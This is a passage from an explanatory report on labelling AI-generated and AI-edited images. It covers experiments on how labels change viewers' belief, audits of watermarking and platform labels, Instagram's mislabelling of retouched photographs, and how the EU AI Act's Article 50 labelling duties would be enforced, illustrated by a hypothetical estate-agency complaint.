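| False | First | −0.23 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |

These effects are modest. If belief follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves an average viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and a fall of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. In the second experiment, the words "edited or digitally altered" reduced belief by 0.12 on average and "generated using artificial intelligence" by 0.18, a difference within the margin of error. Viewers found the "edited" wording less informative about how the picture was made.

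The "AI-generated" label hardly affected people's stated willingness to share the post. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes an advertising study that found a much stronger response, but clicking on an ad is a different decision from sharing a news picture.

All the pictures in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues were AI-generated and misleading, so any loss of belief in them was an improvement. Even the "edited" label appeared on wholly generated images, so the experiments can't show how viewers would respond to that label on a real photograph that somebody has sharpened.

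### Labels on true posts

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true posts. Its 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each saw 24 posts that paired a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong pictures.

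Labels helped slightly with false claims that used AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 percent of them when the image carried a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. The researchers measured the overall result with a standard score for telling true from false:

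*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

Here *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and a *d′* of 0 means that someone can't tell the two apart. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone who favours neither answer would be right about 59 percent of the time at the first score and 58 percent at the second. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels clearly didn't make people better judges overall. Participants apparently took the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture. About three quarters of those who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

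*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, based on two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labels reduced belief in true posts. *It Works When It Works*, however, found that labels changed what people thought about a picture's origin but not whether they thought it was truthful. The evidence leans towards labels reducing belief in true posts somewhat, but how much probably depends on the pictures and on the question researchers ask.

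These true posts used AI-generated illustrations, which people may have good reason to distrust as evidence. A photograph wrongly labelled as AI-generated is more like an accurate enhanced picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed some of these photographs to one group. That group did not believe true claims with photographs significantly less than the group that saw correct labels. But each participant saw only two such photographs with true claims, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

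*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* suggests why a label might lower trust in an image. Readers in its experiments assumed that AI had done all the work on the labelled headlines. The photographer Matt Suess worried about the same reaction after he used generative fill to remove a dust spot from a photo of a sunrise over a Utah canyon. Instagram and Threads automatically labelled the picture "Made with AI", and Suess told Dave Lee that a casual viewer would think "the whole thing was a prompt". The European Commission's exemption for dust removal seems right here, because the label would lower trust in the photo without warning anyone about a real change.

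### The implied authenticity effect

When some AI images carry labels, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the implied truth effect, in which fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines make the rest more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

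For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed six photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered images to each of 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the rating of its own image by about 0.091 points (0.27 standard deviations), and seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019 points (0.057 standard deviations). The "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels worked equally well, but the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so this was a weak test of wording.

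The increase for unlabelled pictures is about a fifth of the label's direct effect, but it applies to many more pictures if labels are rare. Suppose a platform labels a share *p* of its AI images. Using the study's figures, the average change in their perceived authenticity is:

change = −0.091*p* + 0.019(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is about 17 percent. If the platform labels fewer than that, labelling would on balance make its AI images slightly more believable. But the study labelled half of the AI images, and viewers who rarely see a label may infer less from a missing one, so the real threshold could be lower.

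The increase isn't always harmful either. In the German study it was clearest for authentic photographs, so their ratings moved in the right direction. It does harm when the unlabelled picture misleads, as with the false claims in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. An unlabelled photograph that someone altered by hand would benefit from it too.

Not every study has found the effect. *It Works When It Works* found a net effect close to zero, apparently because labels made unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of headlines found no such spillover. The effect is probably real in some settings, but the German figure may not hold on every platform.

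### Notices on retouched photographs

Before AI labels, campaigners and health advisers hoped that labels on digitally retouched advertisements would protect women's body image. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* mentions a 2012 Israeli law that made such labels compulsory. By 2013, early studies had produced mixed results on whether they worked.

*Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) used eye tracking to see where 60 women looked in fashion advertisements. The advertisements had no label, a general label, or a label naming the altered body parts. Women noticed both kinds of label. The groups showed no overall difference in how much they looked at particular body areas, but individual recordings suggested that reading a specific label drew women's eyes to the part it named.

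That could be a drawback in a fashion advertisement, because the notice may encourage women to study the feature that makes them feel worse. In a police photograph of a stolen guitar, however, a notice should draw the viewer's eye to the altered logo. But this study measured attention rather than understanding, and a woman who looks at a retouched waist still doesn't know its real size.

### Quizzes, surveys and ordinary scrolling

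People taking a quiz know to look for fakes but lack most of the clues they would normally use, such as who posted the picture and what other witnesses say. People scrolling as usual have more context but little reason to examine a picture closely. A quiz score could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people spot fakes in daily life. Quizzes also give equal weight to mistaking a fake for a real picture and mistaking a real picture for a fake. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, an AI-generated picture showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Even someone who strongly suspected a fake would have had good reason to stop the trains, because dismissing a real picture could have put passengers in danger.

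Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary reading. They gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and asked about the picture's origin only afterwards. People remembered the origin poorly, and many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was authentic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who already distrust what they see may not be swayed by a small line of text, which is a reason to expect labels to have weaker effects on a real feed than in a survey.

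### What a label on an enhanced photograph should say

"AI-generated" is inaccurate for a sharpened photograph, and people take it as a reason to doubt the whole post. "Manipulated" suggests an intent to deceive. Participants in the focus groups of Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggested "enhanced with AI" and "edited with AI", which are more accurate. But "enhanced" may reassure people too much, as it did with the altered video of the Minneapolis shooting.

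A useful label would say that the picture began as a photograph, name the operation and warn about any detail the software may have invented. For the Auckland picture, it could read "Photograph sharpened with AI. The logo and faces may be wrong." The warning needs to be on the picture itself. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice proposes an icon with a second layer of information about what AI changed, but somebody who spends a few seconds on a post is unlikely to open that layer.

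Giving the reason for using AI may also help. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it gave a plain disclaimer. But a good reason doesn't make the image's details accurate, so it can't replace the warning.

None of these experiments tested such a label on an enhanced photograph. A proper test would use pictures with a known original and only one detail changed by the software. The label would work if it led fewer people to believe the Squier logo while just as many still believed that police had recovered a stolen bass. The test should also run for weeks in a realistic feed, because most of these studies measured a single sitting. Viewers who see the same notice on every other phone picture may stop reading it.

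## Audits of how AI tools and platforms label images

For a viewer to see an automatic AI label, four steps usually have to work. The tool has to mark the picture, the file has to keep the mark until somebody uploads it, the platform has to read the mark, and the platform then has to show a label. If *m*, *k*, *r* and *d* are the shares of pictures that get through each step in turn, then:

share labelled = *m* × *k* × *r* × *d*

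If labelling takes four steps and each works 90 percent of the time, only 66 percent of AI images end up with a label. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have tested this process from outside, mostly by generating pictures, posting them and counting the labels. They used wholly AI-generated material, which should be the easiest kind to label.

### Which generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's, or of a flood if the tool refused. They then searched the saved files for AI metadata, C2PA records and the two invisible watermarks that had a public detector. They also counted marks that a provider described in its documentation.

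Nineteen of the 50 generators (38 percent) used some kind of machine-readable mark. Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 (28 percent) marked their output consistently.

| Type of generator | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 8 of 10 |
| App using another company's model and naming it | 6 of 15 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
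| App that doesn't name its model | 3 of 15 |

Many of the smaller apps ran models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies offer a watermark, but it was often missing from the apps' pictures. Six systems relied on metadata alone. Only four generators automatically put a visible notice on the picture, and another five made the notice optional or removed it for paying customers. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, so the true share of generators that mark their pictures could be somewhat higher.

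Later tests cover far fewer tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) checked 17 images and videos from ten popular tools on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after EU and Californian marking rules began to apply. Fifteen carried a machine-readable mark, and the other two, from Luma, had only a visible logo. These results may overstate progress since 2025, because the test left out the small apps that did worst that year, and large companies were already marking most of their output then.

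Outsiders also need a way to read the marks. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have none, and among the rest, only one detector recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Cropping is one likely cause of such misses. According to EBU (2026), Reuters found in July that Meta's new detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

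### How many posted AI images get a label

In its first audit of platforms, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

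The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether C2PA records survive an upload. Its reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a valid record and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One video can't establish how often platforms label AI content, but the same result on all eight is good evidence that they routinely removed the records.

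Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares the results with those of the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who posted 17 files from a new account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
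|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 videos |
| TikTok | About a third | 4 of 9 images, 6 of 8 videos |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 8 of 9 images, 6 of 8 videos |
| X | Not tested | 4 of 9 images, 3 of 8 videos |

Instagram's result changed the most. A platform that labels one image in seven would almost never label eight out of nine by chance, so either Instagram's system had improved or the files were much easier for it to read. According to an analysis of the March audit by the media standards body IPTC, Instagram seemed at that time to read a standard metadata field for AI content, which Meta's own generator fills in, but not C2PA records, which Google and OpenAI use. In September it labelled images from all three companies. This is consistent with Instagram having started to read C2PA records, but nine images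 from one account can't confirm it.

Auditors who generate their own files know what they uploaded, but ordinary users may choose other tools or remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts, mostly videos, and judged a random 500 by eye. Among the 400 posts they had found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deep fakes under their reading of EU law. Of these, 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share for such posts could plausibly be from 20 to 48 percent.

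The unlabelled share among all deep fakes could be higher or lower, because the researchers counted only material with clear signs of generation. Five posts they had judged unclear or apparently genuine carried an AI label. An earlier audit by AI Forensics, from 2025, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results and 23 percent on Instagram, but the Instagram figure came from 13 posts.

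### Where the label gets lost

| Point of failure | Example | Can an outside audit identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool added no mark | Luma's image and video | Yes, by checking the new file |
| The file lost its mark before upload | A screenshot of a marked image | Yes, by checking the file again just before upload |
| The platform didn't read the mark | LinkedIn apparently ignored the metadata field Meta uses | Not with certainty |
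| The platform read the mark but showed no label | Some platforms use C2PA data only internally | Not with certainty |

The survey of 50 generators measured only the first step. Indicator's overall percentages combine all four steps, and it found that results also depended on the device used for the upload. The sample of public posts can't separate the steps either, because outsiders don't know how those posts were made or what marks the files once carried.

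The September upload test can separate the tools' failures from the platforms'. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads. Of the 23 they missed, only five were Luma files without a machine-readable mark. The other 18, more than three quarters of the misses, already carried one when they were uploaded. Six of those 18 came from Kling AI and carried only ordinary metadata and a visible logo. Two Luma uploads received a label despite having no machine-readable mark, perhaps because Instagram and YouTube also use other methods.

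When a platform shows no label, an outsider can't tell whether it ignored the image's mark or read it and displayed nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on C2PA, told Indicator that platforms' C2PA data "is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". Comparing how a platform treats different files can still narrow down the cause. In September TikTok labelled Gemini's image but not OpenAI's, though both carried C2PA records. TikTok was able to show a label, so it probably failed to interpret OpenAI's record.

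Some labelling failures involve both the AI tool and the platform. IPTC found that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and that Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, argued that platforms have the talent to read C2PA and lack only the will. Incompatible versions are a technical obstacle, but a platform could overcome it, since LinkedIn recognised all the content from both companies.

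The companies have said little in their defence. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's first audit, but they described labelling as a work in progress and didn't dispute the findings. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond, though Google told The Washington Post that adoption of Content Credentials would take time. When Meta signed the EU's code on marking and labelling in July 2026, it warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026).

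### How a speck of dust became "Made with AI"

The upload audits counted only missing labels. They included no ordinary photographs, so they provide no false positive rate. The best-documented mistaken labels date from May 2024, when Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it.

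The photographer Peter Yan asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, why his photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan wrote that he had used "only Photoshop to clean up some spots". According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024), he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool. A PetaPixel reporter then reproduced the problem by removing a tiny speck from another photograph. The label came about like this:

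1. The reporter selected the speck and used Photoshop's Generative Fill, which replaced it with AI-generated pixels.
2. Photoshop saved the picture with a C2PA record that listed the actions and named Adobe Firefly, the company's generative AI. This was correct.
3. Instagram looked for what Meta called industry-standard indicators of AI, and found them in the file.
4. Instagram reduced the record to a yes or no, and showed "Made with AI" above the whole photograph.
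5. Viewers saw those words without the editing history, which invited the misreading that the photographer Matt Suess worried about.

The useful information was lost at the fourth step because the record described a small edit to a photograph, but Instagram had only one label for any involvement of AI. Meta never published its exact method, but another PetaPixel test supports this explanation. When the reporter pasted the edited picture into a new document and saved it again, the label disappeared, although the picture looked the same.

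PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) tested more tools and found that whether Instagram flagged a photo had little to do with how much the edit changed it.

| What the reporter uploaded | "Made with AI" label? |
|---|---|
| Photograph with a speck removed by Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph with the same kind of speck removed by the Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill | No |
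| Photograph with a dog replaced by a kitten, using Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Photograph edited with Sky Replacement | No |
| Photograph processed with AI noise reduction or Super Resolution | No |
| Image downloaded from Meta's AI generator | Yes |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's generator | No |

Generative Remove also uses Firefly, but it was still in early access and didn't yet write a C2PA record. A photographer could therefore use it to delete a lamppost without getting a label, even though another photographer got one for deleting dust.

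Photographers objected to Instagram's "Made with AI" label. Tony Northrup, cited in PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), argued that nobody cares which tool someone used if the result is identical. Others didn't know they had used AI. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a basketball picture he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected Adobe's cropping tool, according to *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. In DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”*, a commenter similarly suggested that the crop tool had automatically filled a sliver in the corner after straightening. Neither photographer's case was tested, so both explanations are guesses.

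Adobe argued that platforms should use "made with AI" only for wholly generated images and let viewers open the full record for edited ones. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. According to Meta's account, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, minor AI edits had triggered the earlier label and surprised many creators. By early 2026, Meta put "AI info" directly on a post if the signals indicated that AI had created the content, but moved the notice to the post's menu if AI had only modified it.

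This change corrected the false impression but made the information very easy to miss. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed AI labels more than a trillion times and users interacted with them just over 60 million times, or roughly once per 17,000 displays. A display counts even if the person scrolls straight past, so the ratio exaggerates how many people ignored a label they had noticed. But if so few people tapped a visible label, hardly anyone will search a menu for one, even if the edit removed something important.

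The problem had returned by September 2026, when *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) described an "AI Content" label on photographs that users had edited only by removing the background in Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. The site again suspected that metadata was the cause. These are users' complaints rather than a controlled test, but they closely resemble those of 2024. The European Commission lists deleting a background among the edits that need no marking.

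### What the platforms do now

Platforms still depend heavily on marks that other companies add. Nine platforms described searching for these marks in the policies that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed. Pinterest also runs classifiers, which can flag AI images without an obvious mark but make the usual errors of forensic detectors. The table shows the practices of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined in August and September 2026, updated for Meta's change in December.

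| Platform | Signals it says it uses | What users must declare | Labels visible without opening a menu or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard signals | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | 60% |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects, C2PA | Realistic scenes or people that AI generated or someone significantly edited | 100% |
| X | None specified | No general requirement | 100% |
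| YouTube | Its own AI tools, C2PA, an internal detector | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 82% |

Platforms still remove most of the metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from the platforms that allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise those companies' files. TikTok consistently added a new C2PA record of its own label, and YouTube did so for some posts. If someone downloads a labelled picture from X and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have only a watermark to identify it by. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that platforms are not guaranteed to read every company's watermark.

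Until December 2026, Instagram users had to declare realistic AI-generated video and audio, but not images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta extended the rule to realistic images on Instagram and Facebook on 2 December. Minimally edited pictures remain exempt. If Meta detects an undeclared AI image, it limits the post's reach, and it stops recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Under separate rules for advertisements, Meta also labels images that AI has significantly edited.

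Stricter enforcement will probably produce more labels, but it also makes mistakes more harmful to photographers. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram concedes "our systems may not always get this right" and lets creators request a review. Creators can also restore a post's reach by declaring that AI made it. A photographer whose genuine news picture is wrongly flagged may not want to wait for a review, so the rule gives honest people a reason to accept a false label.

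YouTube handles mistakes differently. Creators can remove a label that came from its internal detector, but not one based on signals that YouTube considers more reliable. This makes sense for determining whether AI was involved, but it wouldn't have helped Yan, whose label probably came from an accurate record of a small edit.

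## How the European labelling rules would be enforced

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that offer AI tools and on the professionals who use them. Instagram and TikTok therefore do not break the Act when they fail to label an AI image that somebody else made. An authority that wants to act on a missing label has to trace the image back to the company that offered the tool or the professional who used it.

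### Who owes what

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers must both mark their output and give people a way to detect the marks, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can read does not comply. Marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Feasibility is an objective test, so a small company cannot use its limited resources as an excuse, although the general cost of a technique does count.

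Deployers must label deep fakes so that viewers notice the label without a special tool or an extra click. They cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark or on a notice under layers of menus. By that standard, the post menu where Meta has put "AI info" for edited pictures would be the wrong place for a deployer's label. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a notice that does not spoil them.

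| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that offers an image generator or editor under its own name, free or paid | Mark the output and make the marks detectable |
| Company that retrains another firm's system and offers it under its own name | The same, as provider of the new system |
| Developer who publishes only a model, not a finished system | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
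| Professional who makes a deep fake with AI | Label it visibly |
| Private person who makes a deep fake with AI | None |
| Platform or broadcaster that passes on other people's pictures | None, though the Commission encourages it to keep the marks |

The exemption for private people covers anyone who posts deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity, however many strangers see them. An activity becomes professional if the person regularly earns money from it or does it as a business or freelancer. An influencer with sponsors would therefore have to label a convincing fake of a flooded town. A hobbyist with just as many followers would not, although the tool they used would still have to mark the picture.

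Police forces count as deployers. They are exempt only if a law authorises them to use AI without disclosure to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. If the wrong logo made the Auckland police's picture a deep fake, a European force that made the same mistake would have to label the picture unless such a law applied.

### Dates and fines

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, so a picture made with an older tool in October 2026 may lawfully have no mark. Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has now expired.

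Nobody has to label old pictures retroactively. For images, the guidelines refer to the date when AI generated or altered the picture. On that wording, an agency that edited a photograph on 1 August could publish it in October without a label. An authority therefore has to establish when an image was edited, which is much harder to find out than its posting date. The Commission is stricter about AI-written text on matters of public interest, which needs a label if it is published on or after 2 August, even if AI wrote it earlier.

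The maximum fine depends on the offender's size. If *T* is a company's worldwide annual turnover:

large company: the higher of €15 million and 0.03*T*

small or medium-sized company: the lower of €15 million and 0.03*T*

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. An estate agency that turns over €2 million a year can be fined at most €60,000, while a technology company that turns over €100 billion can be fined up to €3 billion. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine iMagazine, also puts the maximum for the largest companies in the billions. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

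Some Chinese reports gave the maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules as 7 percent of turnover. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), that figure applies instead to prohibited practices, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent.

These are maximum fines, and an ordinary first offence should cost far less. Authorities have to weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how well the offender cooperated.

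### What the code of practice requires

The Act specifies what a marking system must achieve but not which technique to use. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, addressed this in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026 after three rounds of consultation. They concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements for images that can spread online. Providers that sign the code must therefore use both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

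A provider may later switch to a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well. A single technique is also enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if the images cannot leave it.

Signatories must also keep existing metadata, as far as feasible, when someone uploads a marked picture for editing. They must forbid users to remove it and must not sell tools for doing so. Recording the type of operation, the most valuable measure for edited photographs, remains optional.

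The rules on detection are more demanding:

- The public must be able to check a picture free of charge wherever the public may see it. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a fee if its detector is expensive to run.
- Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free access without a limit on the number of checks.
- A user can download the result as a signed file containing a hash of the picture, the name or address of the detector and the time of the check.
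- The result must identify its basis, such as metadata or a watermark, where that is technically feasible.
- A provider that shuts down its own detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities, so that older pictures remain checkable.

The signed result is important because a listing or post can disappear within minutes of a complaint, and a screenshot of a detector's verdict is easy to fake. With the signed result and its hash, an authority can later show which file somebody checked and when.

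By 2 February 2027, signatories must also give people a way to check for watermarks from different companies. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, add a public marker to each image that names the right detector, build a shared detector or use a comparable solution.

Forensic detection remains optional for providers. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's standard. That judgement follows from the test results, in which even good detectors missed most small edits. A provider therefore cannot offer a forensic detector instead of marking, but may offer one as an extra and restrict it to verified experts. The finding concerns what providers must supply, so an authority can still use a forensic detector as a lead in an investigation.

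The code is weakest in its treatment of error. Signatories must test their marks against cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. They must demonstrate low error rates, but the code sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company uses its own benchmarks. Two signatories could therefore both report success even if one loses a much larger share of its marks than the other.

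### Who signed, and what signing changes

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission's list had 266 signatories, of whom 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, Lithuanian news sites, advertising agencies and the National Bank of Romania.

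Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Samsung, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list of signatories. Adobe, Apple and Samsung make the phones and programs people use to edit many ordinary photographs, so the code has a gap in its coverage of AI-enhanced pictures. Even without signing, Adobe promotes signed metadata and Apple plans to use Google's watermark. The Act applies to all these companies whether or not they sign the code.

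According to the European Commission's online guide to the code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. It mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The authorities will focus on whether a signatory has done what the code requires, and they may treat its commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that opts out of part of the code loses the benefit of signing for that part.

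A company that hasn't signed the code has to show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them one by one with the code's. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its systems. Different national authorities will assess these companies individually, so a company could satisfy one authority but not another. Even for signatories, the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

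### A complaint about a missing pylon

Suppose an estate agency in Kraków is hired to sell a house in January 2027. An employee photographs the garden, asks ChatGPT to remove the electricity pylon behind it and uploads the result to a property portal without a label. A buyer travels 200 kilometres to see the house, finds the pylon and complains to Poland's AI office. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the buyer doesn't have to show a financial loss.

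The complaint should go to the national authority. The AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its remit therefore includes whether OpenAI marks ChatGPT's pictures, but not whether OpenAI's customers label them.

The Polish office should first save the listing, with its date and wording, because the agency could add a label the same day. It should then download the picture, run it through a watermark detector and keep the signed result. After that, it must prove four things.

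**An AI system made the change.** The portal has stripped the signed metadata, but the watermark is still readable and identifies the picture as the output of an OpenAI system. The agency could still say that the employee used ChatGPT only to brighten the sky, which needs no label, and painted out the pylon by hand, because the watermark would be the same in either case.

To answer this, the office can ask the agency for the original photograph, the file ChatGPT produced and the chat. If the ChatGPT file still has a valid signature and contains no pylon, the pylon was gone by the time OpenAI's system signed the file. The employee could still have removed the pylon before uploading the photograph. An entry for object removal in the metadata would rule that out, but recording the operation is optional. The chat would settle the question because it contains the uploaded photograph and the request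 to remove the pylon.

**The edit dates from 2 August 2026 or later.** The signed metadata includes a time stamp. If it is lost, the date of the original photograph sets the earliest possible date for the edit. Camera clocks can be wrong and ordinary metadata is easy to change, but the agency's contract with the seller also dates from January. The time on the detector's result shows only when the office checked the picture.

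**The agency acted professionally.** This is the easiest point, because the listing carries the agency's name and the agency earns a commission. The employee is not a separate deployer. If a freelance photographer made the edit under the agency's direction, the agency would still be responsible. If the agency had ordered photographs but had no say in whether the photographer used AI, the photographer would probably be the deployer, and the office would have to start a new case. A private owner who edited a picture to sell their own home would most likely not have to label it.

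**The picture misleads about something that matters.** The original photograph or a visit to the garden proves that the pylon exists. None of the Commission's examples of deep fakes concerns property, but they include advertising pictures that make a product look better than it is. The agency's best argument is that the guidelines treat background changes in product advertisements as minor if their purpose is clearly aesthetic. That argument works for an advertisement showing a car in front of a mountain, but a house buyer pays partly for the view. The office's case would be weaker if the next picture in the listing showed the pylon, because the office has to judge the presentation as a whole. It doesn't have to prove that the agency meant to deceive anyone.

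The chat and the original photograph give the office a strong case. It would probably order the agency to correct the listing, perhaps with a modest fine. But the agency could comply by adding the words "edited with AI" to the picture. The Act requires it to disclose that AI altered the photograph, not what the AI removed, so the next buyer might still travel to Kraków without knowing about the pylon. Making the agency mention the pylon is a matter for consumer law.

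### The same edit with an unmarked tool

Now suppose the employee runs an open-weight model on the office computer. The model adds no watermark, and the employee uploads a screenshot of the result. The picture looks identical to the first, and the buyer makes the same complaint.

The choice of tool matters more than the screenshot. A screenshot of ChatGPT's picture would probably still have carried the watermark, but the open-weight model's picture never had one.

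The office can still prove that the pylon is missing from the picture by comparing it with the garden. It can also show that an estate agency published the picture and, from the sales contract, that the edit is recent. But it has no evidence that AI made the edit. The agency says that a relative painted the pylon out by hand, and Article 50 doesn't apply to hand retouching.

A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the watermark was as evidence. Suppose 70 percent of such removals involve AI and the rest are done by hand. Suppose also that 60 percent of the AI edits come from tools that add a watermark, and that the detector finds 98 percent of those watermarks and wrongly reports one on 0.1 percent of hand-edited pictures.

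| Detector's result | Calculation | Chance that AI was used |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | 0.7 × 0.588 / (0.7 × 0.588 + 0.3 × 0.001) | 99.9% |
| No watermark found | 0.7 × 0.412 / (0.7 × 0.412 + 0.3 × 0.999) | 49% |

The detector finds a mark in 0.588 of AI edits (60 percent of 98 percent) and finds none in the other 0.412. When it finds no mark, the office has roughly even odds, which are not a basis for a fine.

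A forensic detector would add little. It would probably miss the edit if the pixels around the pylon were still original. If the employee's model had redrawn the whole picture, the detector might flag it, but the agency could admit to AI noise reduction and deny the rest.

| What the office must prove | Picture from ChatGPT | Screenshot from an unmarked tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI removed the pylon | Watermark, signed file and chat | No proof without an admission or an inspection |
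| The edit is recent enough | Time stamp, original photograph or sales contract | Original photograph or sales contract |
| The use was professional | Listing and commission | Listing and commission |
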